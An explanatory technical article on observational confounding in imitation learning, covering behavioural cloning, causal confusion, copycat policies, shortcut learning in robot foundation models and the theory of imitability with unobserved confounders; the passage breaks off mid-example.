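# Observational confounding in imitation learning, invariant risk minimisation, and how both differ from self-delusion

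## Confounding, intervention and learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning model to do a task from recordings of a demonstrator doing it. Engineers use it when they have no good numerical measure of success to train on, which is common in robotics and driving. It can go wrong through observational confounding, where a factor missing from the recording or from the model's inputs affects both what the demonstrator did and what the recording contains. The model then learns a correlation between the two that held during the demonstrations but may not hold once the model is in control.

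The demonstrator is called the expert and the model is called the imitator. The imitator learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations. The expert can be a person with a joystick, a scripted controller or an already trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). The recording is a sequence of pairs, each consisting of a state of the environment and the action the expert took in it.

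Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, treats those pairs as an ordinary prediction problem: given the state, predict the expert's action. With M recorded pairs (s, a), training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss

(1/M) Σ ℓ(a, f(s, θ))

where f(s, θ) is the policy's output in state s and ℓ measures how far that output falls from the expert's action. For a steering angle, ℓ is usually the squared error. For a choice among a few discrete moves, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's move. The imitator never has to act during training. The drawback comes later, when small errors carry it into states the expert never visited and it makes larger errors there. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, give this as the reason that cloning tends to need a lot of data.

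Their alternative, adversarial imitation, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the imitator's, and its output supplies a reward, which the imitator learns to increase by trial and error, as in reinforcement learning. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) gives one such reward, −ln(1 − D(s, a)), where D(s, a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the pair came from the expert. This reward rises as the imitator gets harder to tell apart from the expert. On a simulated humanoid, Ho and Ermon matched the expert's performance with every size of dataset they tried, while cloning never got past 60% of it. On a reaching task, however, cloning needed less data. The imitator also needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning had needed to produce the expert.

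Both methods score the imitator by how closely it resembles the recording, and neither represents the reasons for the expert's actions. This is fine if there are no unobserved confounders, so that the imitator can observe everything the expert could. Enough demonstrations then determine the expert's policy. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) state this assumption in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* and add that realistic systems rarely meet it. A small example can show what happens when it fails.

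### The grass-sand maze

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2020) compares two agents that start at the foot of a T-shaped maze. The floor is either sand or grass. A reward pill lies at the end of the left or right arm, and the episode ends when the agent reaches the end of either arm. Agent A trained only in mazes where sand came with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right. Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and pill position, so the floor carried no information about where the pill was.

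Both agents learned by reinforcement learning from the pill's reward, without an expert to imitate. The example also applies to imitation learning, because agent A's mazes would be ambiguous for any learner. In those mazes, "go to the pill" and "go left on sand, right on grass" lead to the same behaviour and earn the same reward.

A causal graph of the maze has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The four variables are the side of the pill (R), the type of floor (F), the end the agent walks to (T), and whatever process picks the maze (C), which the analyst does not observe. Arrows run from C to R and F, since the choice of maze fixes both. Arrows also run from R and F to T, since either could influence where the agent goes, and the open question is how strong each influence is.

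C is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even when neither affects the other. Anyone who sees sand in one of agent A's mazes can be certain that the pill is on the left, even though putting down sand does not move the pill.

### Conditioning and intervening

An analyst can try to measure how the pill affects the agent in two ways. The first is conditioning, in which the analyst takes all the runs where the pill was on the left and finds the fraction in which the agent went left. This gives P(T = left | R = left) without changing anything in the maze. But in agent A's mazes, the pill is on the left exactly when the floor is sand, so the result mixes any effect of the pill with any effect of the floor.

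The analyst can instead put the pill on the left by hand, whatever the floor is. This is an intervention, written do(R = left). It deletes the arrow from C to R in the graph, because the process that picks the maze no longer decides where the pill goes, and it leaves every other arrow in place. Sand and grass floors now both occur with a pill on the left.

Written out, the two quantities look almost the same:

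P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f | R = left)

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) P(F = f)

Each line is an average, over floor types, of how often the agent goes left when the pill is on the left, and only the weights differ. Suppose the two floors are equally common and an idealised agent always goes left on sand and right on grass. Conditioning puts all the weight on sand, because left-hand pills come only with sand, so the average is 1. Intervening gives each floor a weight of one half, so the average is ½. For an agent that always walks to the pill, both lines equal 1.

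The second line follows from the graph. Moving the pill does nothing to the floor, so the floor types keep their usual proportions. With the arrow from C to R gone, pill side and floor type are independent, so those proportions are the same whichever side the pill is on. And the agent responds to a given floor and pill side in the same way however the pill got there, since C reaches the agent only through those two variables. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of a causal-inference textbook, derive the general version by the same kind of reasoning and call it the adjustment formula:

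P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The formula does not hold for every z, but it does hold if z satisfies the backdoor criterion. This requires that no variable in z is a direct or indirect effect of x, and that z blocks every path between x and y that starts with an arrow into x. Such paths carry correlation but no influence of x. The maze has one, R ← C → F → T. Holding the floor type F fixed blocks it, and the pill does not affect the floor, so adjusting for F is enough even if C is unobserved.

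Effects of x are excluded from the controls because adding them can make an estimate worse. Suppose the analyst also recorded whether the agent got the pill and looked only at the successful runs. The agent ended up on the pill's side in all of these runs by definition, so the idealised floor-follower and the idealised pill-seeker would look identical even if the pill had been placed at random.

Confounding can reverse the apparent direction of an effect as well as exaggerate its size. In a drug example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 78% of the patients who took the drug recovered, against 83% of those who did not. But among both men and women, patients who took the drug recovered more often than those who did not. Women recovered less often than men and were much more likely to take the drug, which lowered its overall recovery rate. After adjusting for sex, the recovery rate is about 83%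 with the drug and 78% without it.

The formula also requires each value of x to occur at least sometimes with each value of z. To use it on agent A, for example, the analyst needs to know how often A goes left when the floor is grass and the pill is on the left. A's training mazes never contain that combination, so watching A in them can't provide this number, and someone has to create the missing cases.

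### What the experiment found

Déletang and colleagues did create them. For each run, they picked one of the two correlated mazes at random, randomly decided whether to switch the pill to the other arm, and let the agent walk. They estimated the probabilities from 1,000 runs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left, pill observed on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Goes right, pill observed on the right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
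| Goes left, pill placed on the left by intervention | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Goes right, pill placed on the right by intervention | 0.473 | 0.996 |

The recurring value of 0.996 probably represents a perfect record. The estimation method starts from a flat prior, so no estimate can reach 1, and 250 correct runs out of 250 would give 251/252, or 0.996.

In the observational data, agent A's probability of going left is 0.983 higher when the pill is on the left than when it is on the right. Under intervention, the difference is 0.536 − (1 − 0.473) = 0.009. For agent B, the difference is 0.992 in both cases. Déletang and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the third decimal place means little, but the pill's position has almost no effect on which way agent A goes, though it seems to be collecting the pill.

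They also intervened on the floor. Agent A then took the end that went with that floor with probability 0.996 for one floor type and 0.987 for the other; agent B's figures were 0.515 and 0.497, about what a coin would give. (The printed results pair grass with left and sand with right, the reverse of the description of the training mazes. This looks like a slip in the labels, and agent A follows the floor on either reading.)

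So observing behaviour cannot distinguish the two agents in mazes where floor and pill go together. Both collect the pill almost every time, and even unlimited footage would not show which one is following the floor. This is because floor and pill are correlated in these mazes. If all four combinations of floor and pill occurred, observation alone would identify agent A. But an analyst who has only the training distribution has to break the correlation deliberately.

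Déletang and colleagues say that agent A settled on the floor because it is the more salient feature. That is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by making the pill bigger. They concede that the maze is also an easy case because the floor is obviously the likely cause, whereas in a realistic environment it can be much harder to find out what a policy relies on than to find out that it ignores what it should be using.

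If we record an expert who always walks to the pill in agent A's mazes, a cloned policy that relies on the floor will predict every recorded action as well as one that relies on the pill, so the two will have the same loss. Testing on held-out recordings from the same mazes won't distinguish them either. Adversarial imitation has the same problem as long as the imitator practises in those mazes, because both policies produce the same state-action pairs and the discriminator can't tell them apart. Which policy training produces depends on factors such as network architecture and the salience of the features, not on the demonstrations.

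Current robot models have the same problem. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and they learn largely from demonstrations. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reports that the limited variety of robot datasets can lead such policies to rely on the camera's viewpoint or the background instead of the task. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test, much like switching the pill, that recombines the colours and positions that instructions refer to, producing layouts that break the pattern of the training data. In one kind of failure, the word "red" triggered a downward movement regardless of what was in the scene. Agent A followed the floor when it faced a similar conflict, whereas the performance of the model π0.5 dropped to near chance and it often stopped moving, possibly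 because the two cues pulled in opposite directions and cancelled out.

### Three forms of observational confounding

In imitation learning the problem takes three forms. First, the imitator's inputs may include something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard brake light, which comes on because the driver has braked. Second, the expert may act on information that the imitator lacks, for instance from an extra sensor, and the imitator then relies on whatever happens to correlate with it. Third, a disturbance that neither of them observes may affect both the recorded actions and the recorded states. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a setting where this happens because the noise lasts over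 several timesteps.

All three arise from recordings of somebody else's behaviour. A model's own actions can also mislead it if it takes them as evidence about the world. Researchers disagree about whether this problem is separate from observational confounding. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the two unrelated, while some later papers treat them as the same problem.

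## Policies that follow a correlate of the expert's reasons

For their brake-light example, De Haan and colleagues imagine two driving policies with the same architecture, cloned from the same recordings of a human driver. Model A gets the full camera image, including the dashboard, while model B gets the image with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the driver's actions well during training. On the road, model B drives well but model A does not, because model A has learned to brake only when the dashboard's brake light is on. The light comes on only once the car is braking, so model A never starts to brake.

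Causal misidentification, which many papers call causal confusion, occurs when a cloned policy fails because it acts on a correlate of the expert's action instead of its cause. The symptom is that the imitator performs worse when it gets more information.

### Why the light predicts braking

Let P stand for whether a pedestrian is in the road, L for the brake light and A for the driver's action, with subscripts for time. The light and the driver's present action are connected by this path:

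Lₜ ← Aₜ₋₁ ← Pₜ₋₁ → Pₜ → Aₜ

A pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago made the driver brake, which turned on the light. The same pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver is still braking, and P(Aₜ = brake | Lₜ = on) is close to 1. No arrow runs from Lₜ to Aₜ, because the driver ignores the light. Wiring the light to stay on would not change how the driver behaves, so P(Aₜ = brake | do(Lₜ = on)) is the driver's usual rate of braking.

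In the general graph, the confounder is the previous state and action together, which influence every component of the present state. Some of those components cause the expert's present action, and the others, which de Haan and colleagues call nuisance variables, only correlate with it.

This can happen even when the imitator has all the information that the expert had. In the driving example, the recording contains everything the driver knew, including the pedestrian, the light and the driver's previous action. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats nuisance variables that the imitator observes as a separate problem from confounders that only the expert observes.

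A model can learn the wrong rule even when it has all the relevant information. Holding Pₜ fixed blocks the path, so once we know about the pedestrian, the light adds nothing. With unlimited data covering every combination of light and pedestrian, the best predictor would ignore the light. But in real recordings, the light is usually on when a pedestrian is present and off otherwise. A policy that follows the light gets about two frames wrong per stop: the one where the driver first brakes and the light is still off, and the one where the driver releases the brake. In 1,000 frames with a single stop, it would be right 99.8% of the time. A light is also much easier to detect in an image than a pedestrian, so a network with limited data may well predict better from the light than from the street.

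As in the grass-sand maze, held-out recordings do not reveal the fault. The two policies behave differently only when the imitator takes over. Aₜ₋₁ is then the imitator's own action, and the light no longer reflects a driver's reaction to a pedestrian. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model must identify the right causes to match the expert's response to every intervention on the state.

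Controlling for the previous state and action can fail to identify those causes from the recording. De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simple simulated driving task, with the previous action added to the state as a nuisance variable. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. After they controlled for the previous state and action, the figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, which would suggest that none of the three was a cause. The previous state and action determine the car's next position and speed, so holding them fixed leaves no variation to learn from, and here too someone has to create the missing cases.

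### What extra information did to cloned policies

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the fault in five tasks: MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the imitator also saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a digit drawn on the game screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number and the game screens had no digit.

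All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more demonstrations, the policies trained on the original version approached the expert's reward. The policies trained on the confounded version either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower held-out loss but earned less reward.

Since the experimenters planted the nuisance variable themselves, we can't tell from these results how often the fault arises naturally. For evidence on that question, they turned to *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), in which Wang and colleagues had trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy saw the car's own recent path and the other did not.

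| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The first row is probably the logarithm of perplexity, since a true perplexity cannot be below 1. The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove about half as far. The collision counts vary too much for their difference alone to be convincing, but the policy with history did worse on all three driving measures. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence that causal misidentification is common in realistic settings. Worse driving is the expected symptom, though the comparison does not show which part of the history caused it.

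### Finding the causes by trial

Their remedy has two stages. Suppose the state has n components, each of which may or may not cause the expert's action. There are then 2ⁿ possible graphs, each of which can be written as a list G of n zeros and ones.

The first stage trains a single network to act as the policy for every graph. For each training example, the computer picks a random G, sets the components marked 0 to zero, and trains the network to predict the expert's action from what remains. The loss is

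E_G[ℓ(f([X ⊙ G, G]), A)]

where X ⊙ G is the masked state. The network also receives G itself, so that it can distinguish a masked component from one whose value happens to be zero. After training, an engineer can pick any set of supposed causes and get the corresponding policy.

The second stage chooses among these policies using information that the demonstrations lack. One version uses rewards:

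1. Draw a graph G with probability proportional to exp(w · G), where w holds one weight per component and starts at zero.
2. Run the policy for that graph for one episode and record its total reward.
3. Refit w by linear regression on all the graphs and rewards so far, and repeat.
4. Return the most probable graph.

Components that raise the reward when the policy can see them get positive weights. The regression fits only n weights, so there is no need to try all 2ⁿ graphs. This works as long as the components' contributions are roughly additive.

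The other version runs a mixture of the policies and queries the expert about what to do in the states where their actions differ most. It then favours the graphs whose policies best predict the expert's answers. This concentrates the expert's time on the states that distinguish the graphs.

Using rewards, the method found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper and performed nearly as well as the unconfounded policy after tens of episodes. In the Atari games Pong and UpNDown, it performed as well as a policy trained without the digit. Expert queries helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. DAgger, a standard method in which the expert repeatedly labels the states an imitator reaches, needed hundreds of queries to do well on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

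The reward version requires a measure of success, and engineers often turn to imitation because they don't have a good one. It needs only a total reward for each episode, which is easier to supply than a reward for every step, but it still requires running policies that may be bad.

The method also needs inputs that separate causes from nuisance variables. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping each would capture one feature of the scene. When they mixed the MountainCar inputs together, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. Larger models make the search much harder. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a search over causal graphs into a robot policy whose image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every subset.

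On Hopper, adversarial imitation earned about the same rewards with and without the added action. It would not help in the grass-sand maze, because the maze's correlation holds no matter who is walking. The link between the previous action and the right next action, however, depends on who is acting. An imitator that copies its own previous actions soon behaves unlike the expert, which the discriminator can detect. The method needed about 1,500 episodes of practice, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

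Pfrommer and colleagues avoid both rewards and expert queries by starting each demonstration in a randomly chosen state. At that first step, no earlier action can act as a confounder, and the random choice removes any link between the state and other things that vary from episode to episode. A nuisance variable such as the brake light should then be independent of the state. Their algorithm masks each component of the observation unless some state variable correlates both with that component and with one of the expert's next few actions.

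With unlimited demonstrations, this procedure almost surely never masks anything the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert's policy stays the same over time and that the expert responds only to observations that reflect the underlying state. The procedure can still leave a nuisance variable unmasked. In a simulated pole-balancing task, where a coloured square showed the last action, the resulting policy did nearly as well as one trained with the square covered by hand. The gap was larger on a simulated two-joint arm, probably because the image encoder had not separated the features cleanly.

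### Copying the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, argue that many reported cases of causal misidentification involve the same correlate, the expert's previous action. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so engineers often give the imitator several frames. Those frames also reveal what the expert has just done. If the expert's actions change slowly, the imitator can predict the next action very accurately by repeating the last one.

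A driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. If it controlled the car, it would wait at the light forever. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and expect it whenever the expert's actions correlate strongly over time and the imitator can recover past actions from its observations.

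To test for it, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it, once on the expert's behaviour and once on the clone's. The clone's actions were more predictable on all six simulated robots. On Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert. Some clones controlling HalfCheetah, a running robot, never moved it from its resting position.

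Their remedy uses only the recorded demonstrations. One part of the policy, the encoder, compresses the observations into a summary eₜ, from which another part predicts the action aₜ. A third network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action aₜ₋₁ from the summary, and the encoder learns to prevent it. Removing everything about the previous action would be a mistake, because the previous and present actions have a lot in common. So the adversary also receives the present action, and the encoder maximises the conditional entropy

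H(aₜ₋₁ | eₜ, aₜ)

This removes from the summary only the information about the previous action that cannot be inferred from the present action. Another penalty limits the total amount of information in the summary.

The average reward on HalfCheetah rose from 820 to 1,250, close to the expert's 1,336. It rose from 592 to 1,296 on a simulated walker, where the expert scored 2,428, and barely changed on a simulated humanoid. De Haan and colleagues' method, with 100 episodes of interaction, scored only 145 on Hopper, while plain cloning scored 293. Wen and colleagues think the method failed to separate the features of these more complicated observations.

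Held-out error was also misleading in Hopper. Adding the adversary alone raised it about tenfold, from 0.0009 to 0.0095, but increased the average reward from 293 to 683, so choosing by held-out error would have selected the worse policy. However, the method did not bring a significant improvement when the inputs were images.

Newer policies can have the opposite problem. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, ran a similar test on three simulated manipulation tasks. Policies trained by ordinary regression again repeated themselves too much. But in diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, the link between successive actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than the expert's. Random sampling could explain part of this. Still, when the team trained the policies to predict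 past actions as well as future ones, the link rose to about the expert's level and performance improved considerably. This remedy is nearly the reverse of Wen and colleagues', so it makes sense to measure which fault a policy has before fixing it.

According to *BPP* (2026), most high-performing robot policies leave out the history and use only the current observation. This removes one source of spurious correlations, but it also rules out tasks that require memory. *BPP* adds that long histories contain other irrelevant patterns a policy can pick up, so blocking the previous action does not make long histories safe to use.

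### Correlates within a single image

A single image can contain nuisance variables too. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a Pong policy that used the score on the screen to predict the expert's moves and played poorly whether or not the score was visible. Its remedy, OREO, first trains a network to assign each region of an image one of 512 codes. Regions showing similar objects tend to get the same code. While the policy trains, OREO repeatedly picks codes at random and masks every region that has them, so whole objects disappear and the policy cannot depend on any one of them.

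OREO raised the mean score from 73.2% to 105.6% of human performance on 27 Atari games with the previous action drawn on the screen. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain in the mean. On Asterix, the score fell from 292 to 181. Pfrommer and colleagues note that OREO weakens the policy's reliance on a nuisance variable without removing it. OREO also doesn't determine which objects matter.

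*GABRIL* (2025) steers the policy's attention during training with a record of where people look. Combining this method with OREO worked better than OREO alone. Gaze is useful because it provides evidence about the expert's reasons that a list of states and actions does not contain.

### Large robot policies

Training on much more data has not solved the problem. *What Matters, When?* (2026) describes visual robustness as unresolved in pretrained vision-language-action models. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trace part of the difficulty to how researchers assemble the data. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes, combines many smaller datasets, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. The dataset an episode comes from is therefore a confounder, because it affects both what the robot sees and what it does.

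To demonstrate this, they fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. In a simulated test, three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment were supposed to put a spoon on a towel but consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears in only one of the smaller datasets.

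Xing and colleagues also calculate how strong the correlation becomes. Suppose two equally large datasets have no tasks and no viewpoints in common, and that task and viewpoint are independent within each. Let u be the task and v the viewpoint. The normalised mutual information between them, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other, is

2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

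where C is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the result is one third. So variety within each dataset helps, but collecting more episodes of the same kind does not. Overlap between the datasets helps as well, because a viewpoint that appears in both no longer reveals which one an episode came from.

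A real-robot experiment in *CUPID* (2025) tested whether removing demonstrations could break such a correlation. A robot arm had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. The demonstrations contained both motions equally often, but each motion appeared more often with a particular background colour. At test time the background was always white, the colour more common with the horizontal pull. A diffusion policy succeeded in 44% of runs. It often pulled the book out horizontally even when another book was on top, causing the top book to fall.

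CUPID estimates how the policy's expected success would change if training gave slightly more weight to a given demonstration. It runs the policy, records which runs succeed, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in those runs. Here it identified horizontal pulls against a white background as harmful. Retraining on the rebalanced data raised the success rate to 84%. Agia's *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports the same experiment and figures.

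Each rate comes from 25 runs, so successes rose from 11 to 21. The size of the improvement is uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap. Since every test used a white background, the result does not show how well the new policy handles the other colour. Like de Haan and colleagues' search over graphs, CUPID depends on outcomes from the imitator's own runs. A rival method that compared the states in successful and failed runs seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

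*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) changes neither the data nor the trained policy. At each step it compares the action probabilities for the original image with those for a copy where the relevant object is masked, and favours actions that depend on the object. On real manipulation tasks this improved on π0 by 108%. The method needs a way to identify the relevant object, which is part of what a policy with causal misidentification fails to do.

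*Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning* (Christie, Qiu et al., 2026) changes the training loss instead. The idea is that if moving a banana on the table does not affect what the robot should do in one situation, that should not affect what it does in similar situations either. For each state s, the method computes the matrix J(s) of the policy's responses to small changes in each input. It groups states where the policy responds to similar inputs, and averages JᵀJ over each group. With n inputs and m action dimensions, the n − m smallest eigenvalues of this average are all zero if the policy ignores the same n − m directions throughout the group. The penalty is the sum of these eigenvalues divided by the sum of all n. Because of this division, making the policy uniformly less sensitive to its inputs does not lower the penalty.

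They tested this on a simulated point that moves in four dimensions towards one of two goals. A switch among its 16 inputs indicates the correct goal. In the demonstrations, the irrelevant inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct goal's coordinates, but this correlation was absent at test time. The point starts roughly 16 units from its goal on average. Plain cloning left it 7.0 units away with a standard network and 5.2 with a diffusion policy, and the new penalty reduced these distances to 3.2 and 2.7. Penalties that only made the policy less sensitive to its inputs did worse than plain cloning.

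The penalty does not favour causes over correlates, since a policy that consistently relied on the wrong inputs would also satisfy it. In this test, the correlation was imperfect, so the demonstrations still provided some signal favouring the real goal. On a real robot arm, the method raised a diffusion policy's average success over three tasks from 18% to 57%, but those tasks did not include the planted correlation. The experiments also used measured quantities, such as object positions, as inputs instead of camera images.

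## Imitating an expert who saw more than the imitator

A policy with causal misidentification fails even though its inputs contain everything it needs. Imitation is harder when the recording leaves out something the expert relied on. The missing variable affects the expert's action. If it also affects how well that action turns out, it is a hidden confounder. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020) work out when an imitator can still do as well as the expert.

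In their main example, an engineer wants to learn from drone footage of a highway when a car should accelerate. The footage shows the driver's acceleration X and the speeds and positions of the driver's car and the car in front, together called Z. The driver also watches the front car's tail light L, which the drone's camera misses. A reward Y, which is not recorded either, measures how well the driver did and depends on X, Z and L.

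### The tail light, step by step

Suppose each variable is either 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or, so a ⊕ b is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they are equal. The opposite of a is ¬a, which is the same as a ⊕ 1. Let Z and another hidden variable U be independent fair coin flips, and let

L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ ¬L

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

To find the expert's reward, substitute the second equation into the third:

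Y = (Z ⊕ L ⊕ 1) ⊕ Z ⊕ L = 1

Z and L each appear twice, and anything combined with itself gives 0. Only the 1 remains, so the expert always earns the full reward.

To find what the footage shows, substitute the first equation into the second:

X = Z ⊕ (Z ⊕ U) ⊕ 1 = ¬U

U is a coin flip independent of Z, so P(X = 1 | Z = z) is ½ for both values of z. To an observer who can't see the tail light, the driver seems to accelerate at random, so a perfect clone will accelerate with probability ½.

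If the clone's action is X′, its reward is

Y = X′ ⊕ Z ⊕ L = X′ ⊕ U

X′ is independent of U, so Y is 1 only half the time. The clone earns 0.5 on average, even though it has copied P(x | z) exactly.

Neither more footage nor adversarial imitation would help, because the clone's pairs of Z and X′ already have the same distribution as the expert's pairs of Z and X. Every policy that sees only Z earns 0.5, since its action can't depend on U.

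### When the graph permits imitation

For the general case, Zhang and colleagues use a partially observable structural causal model. A structural causal model has a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and random noise, like the three equations above. "Partially observable" means that the model also specifies which variables are recorded and which are latent. The reward is always latent here. When the imitator acts, written do(π), the policy π replaces the expert's function for X, and the other functions stay the same.

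The expert's performance is imitable if some policy π, computable from the recorded data, satisfies

P(y | do(π)) = P(y)

in every model that fits the causal graph. The policy has to work in all of them because many models can produce the same recording, and the imitator can't tell which one is true. It also has to match the expert's whole distribution of rewards, so a mediocre expert produces a mediocre imitator.

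The test for imitability is the π-backdoor criterion, which applies the backdoor criterion to the imitator's inputs alone. A set K of these inputs is admissible if it contains no effect of X and blocks every path between X and Y that remains after the arrows leaving X are deleted.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert's performance is imitable if and only if an admissible set exists. The imitating policy is then P(x | k), which is ordinary behavioural cloning with the right inputs.

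One direction of the proof takes two lines:

P(y) = Σ P(k) P(x | k) P(y | do(x), k)

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(k) π(x | k) P(y | do(x), k)

Both sums run over x and k. The first line holds because K blocks the non-causal paths, so once K is fixed, Y depends on x in the same way whether the expert chose x or someone set it from outside. Setting π(x | k) equal to P(x | k) makes the two lines identical. The last factor is the same in both, so nobody needs to know it, and the imitator can therefore match a reward it never observes.

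For the other direction, if there is no admissible set, a chain of hidden common causes connects X to Y whichever inputs the imitator uses. Zhang and colleagues construct a model in which each hidden cause on this chain is a fair coin and each other variable on the relevant paths is the exclusive or of its direct causes. Every coin affects Y through exactly two routes, and the two effects cancel, so the expert always gets the same reward. When the imitator takes over X, it cuts one of these routes. Y then depends on a coin that is independent of everything the imitator sees, so the reward is a coin flip under any policy. Because the imitator can't match the expert in this model, successful imitation can't be guaranteed without an admissible set.

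In the highway graph, deleting the arrow from X to Y leaves the path X ← L → Y. Only L could block it, and L is not among the imitator's inputs. Neither the empty set nor {Z} is admissible, so the driver's performance is not imitable.

Without the arrow from L to Y, the tail light influences the driver but has no direct effect on the reward. The remaining paths are X ← Z → Y and X ← L ← Z → Y. Z blocks both, so cloning P(x | z) is guaranteed to work. The imitator still can't predict individual actions, but it only has to produce them in the right proportions for each value of Z.

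An imitator can also succeed without one of the expert's senses if its other inputs make up for it. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who reacts to a horn H. Let F, B and S say whether there are cars in front, behind and to the side, with

H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S, X = H and Y = ¬X ⊕ F ⊕ B ⊕ S

The driver always earns 1. An imitator with no microphone but a full set of cameras can compute F ⊕ B ⊕ S and also earn 1. If it loses the side camera, every policy available to it earns 0.5.

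Adding inputs can also do harm. In a simulated version of the highway, Zhang and colleagues added a car on the left, whose braking W the drone does record. The left-hand driver brakes because of the tail light or the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. In this graph {Z} is admissible, but adding W makes the set inadmissible. If we know that the left-hand car is braking and the tail light is off, bad weather becomes a more likely explanation, so two unrelated causes become correlated. A variable like W, where two arrows on a path meet, is called a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path.

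Among moments when the left-hand car brakes, the expert's actions are correlated with the weather, but the clone's are not. Zhang and colleagues measured the L1 distance between the imitator's and expert's reward distributions, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It was 0.0018 for a policy that used Z and 0.2937 for one that used both Z and W.

### Predicting a policy's reward is a different problem

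A causal effect is identifiable if it can be computed from the recorded data and the graph. An engineer who can compute the effect of every policy may still be unable to find one that matches the expert.

Take a graph in which X affects W and W affects Y, while a hidden variable U affects both X and Y. Suppose for the moment that the recording includes Y. The effect of X is then identifiable by the front-door formula:

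P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | x) Σ_x′ P(y | w, x′) P(x′)

This works because X affects Y only through W, and U does not affect W. The first factor gives the effect of X on W, and the inner sum adjusts for X to give the effect of W on Y.

In Zhang and colleagues' example of a model with this graph, U is a fair coin, X = U, W = X and Y = U ⊕ ¬W. The expert always earns 1, but the imitator doesn't see U, so every policy available to it earns 0.5 on average.

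(Strictly, the formula needs every combination of w and x′ to occur in the data, and here W always equals X. A little noise fixes this. If W differs from X one time in ten, the expert earns 0.9 and every policy still earns 0.5.)

Imitation can also succeed when nobody can compute the reward of any policy because the hidden variable and Y are both unrecorded. A policy that copies P(x) reproduces the expert's distribution of W and therefore of Y, whatever Y may be.

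### What the recorded probabilities can add

The theorem covers every model that fits the graph. Some of these models do not fit the recorded data, and a policy may match the expert in all those that do. Zhang and colleagues call this practical imitability.

They use the same graph with different functions:

X = U_X ⊕ U_Y, W = X ⊕ U_W and Y = W ⊕ U_Y

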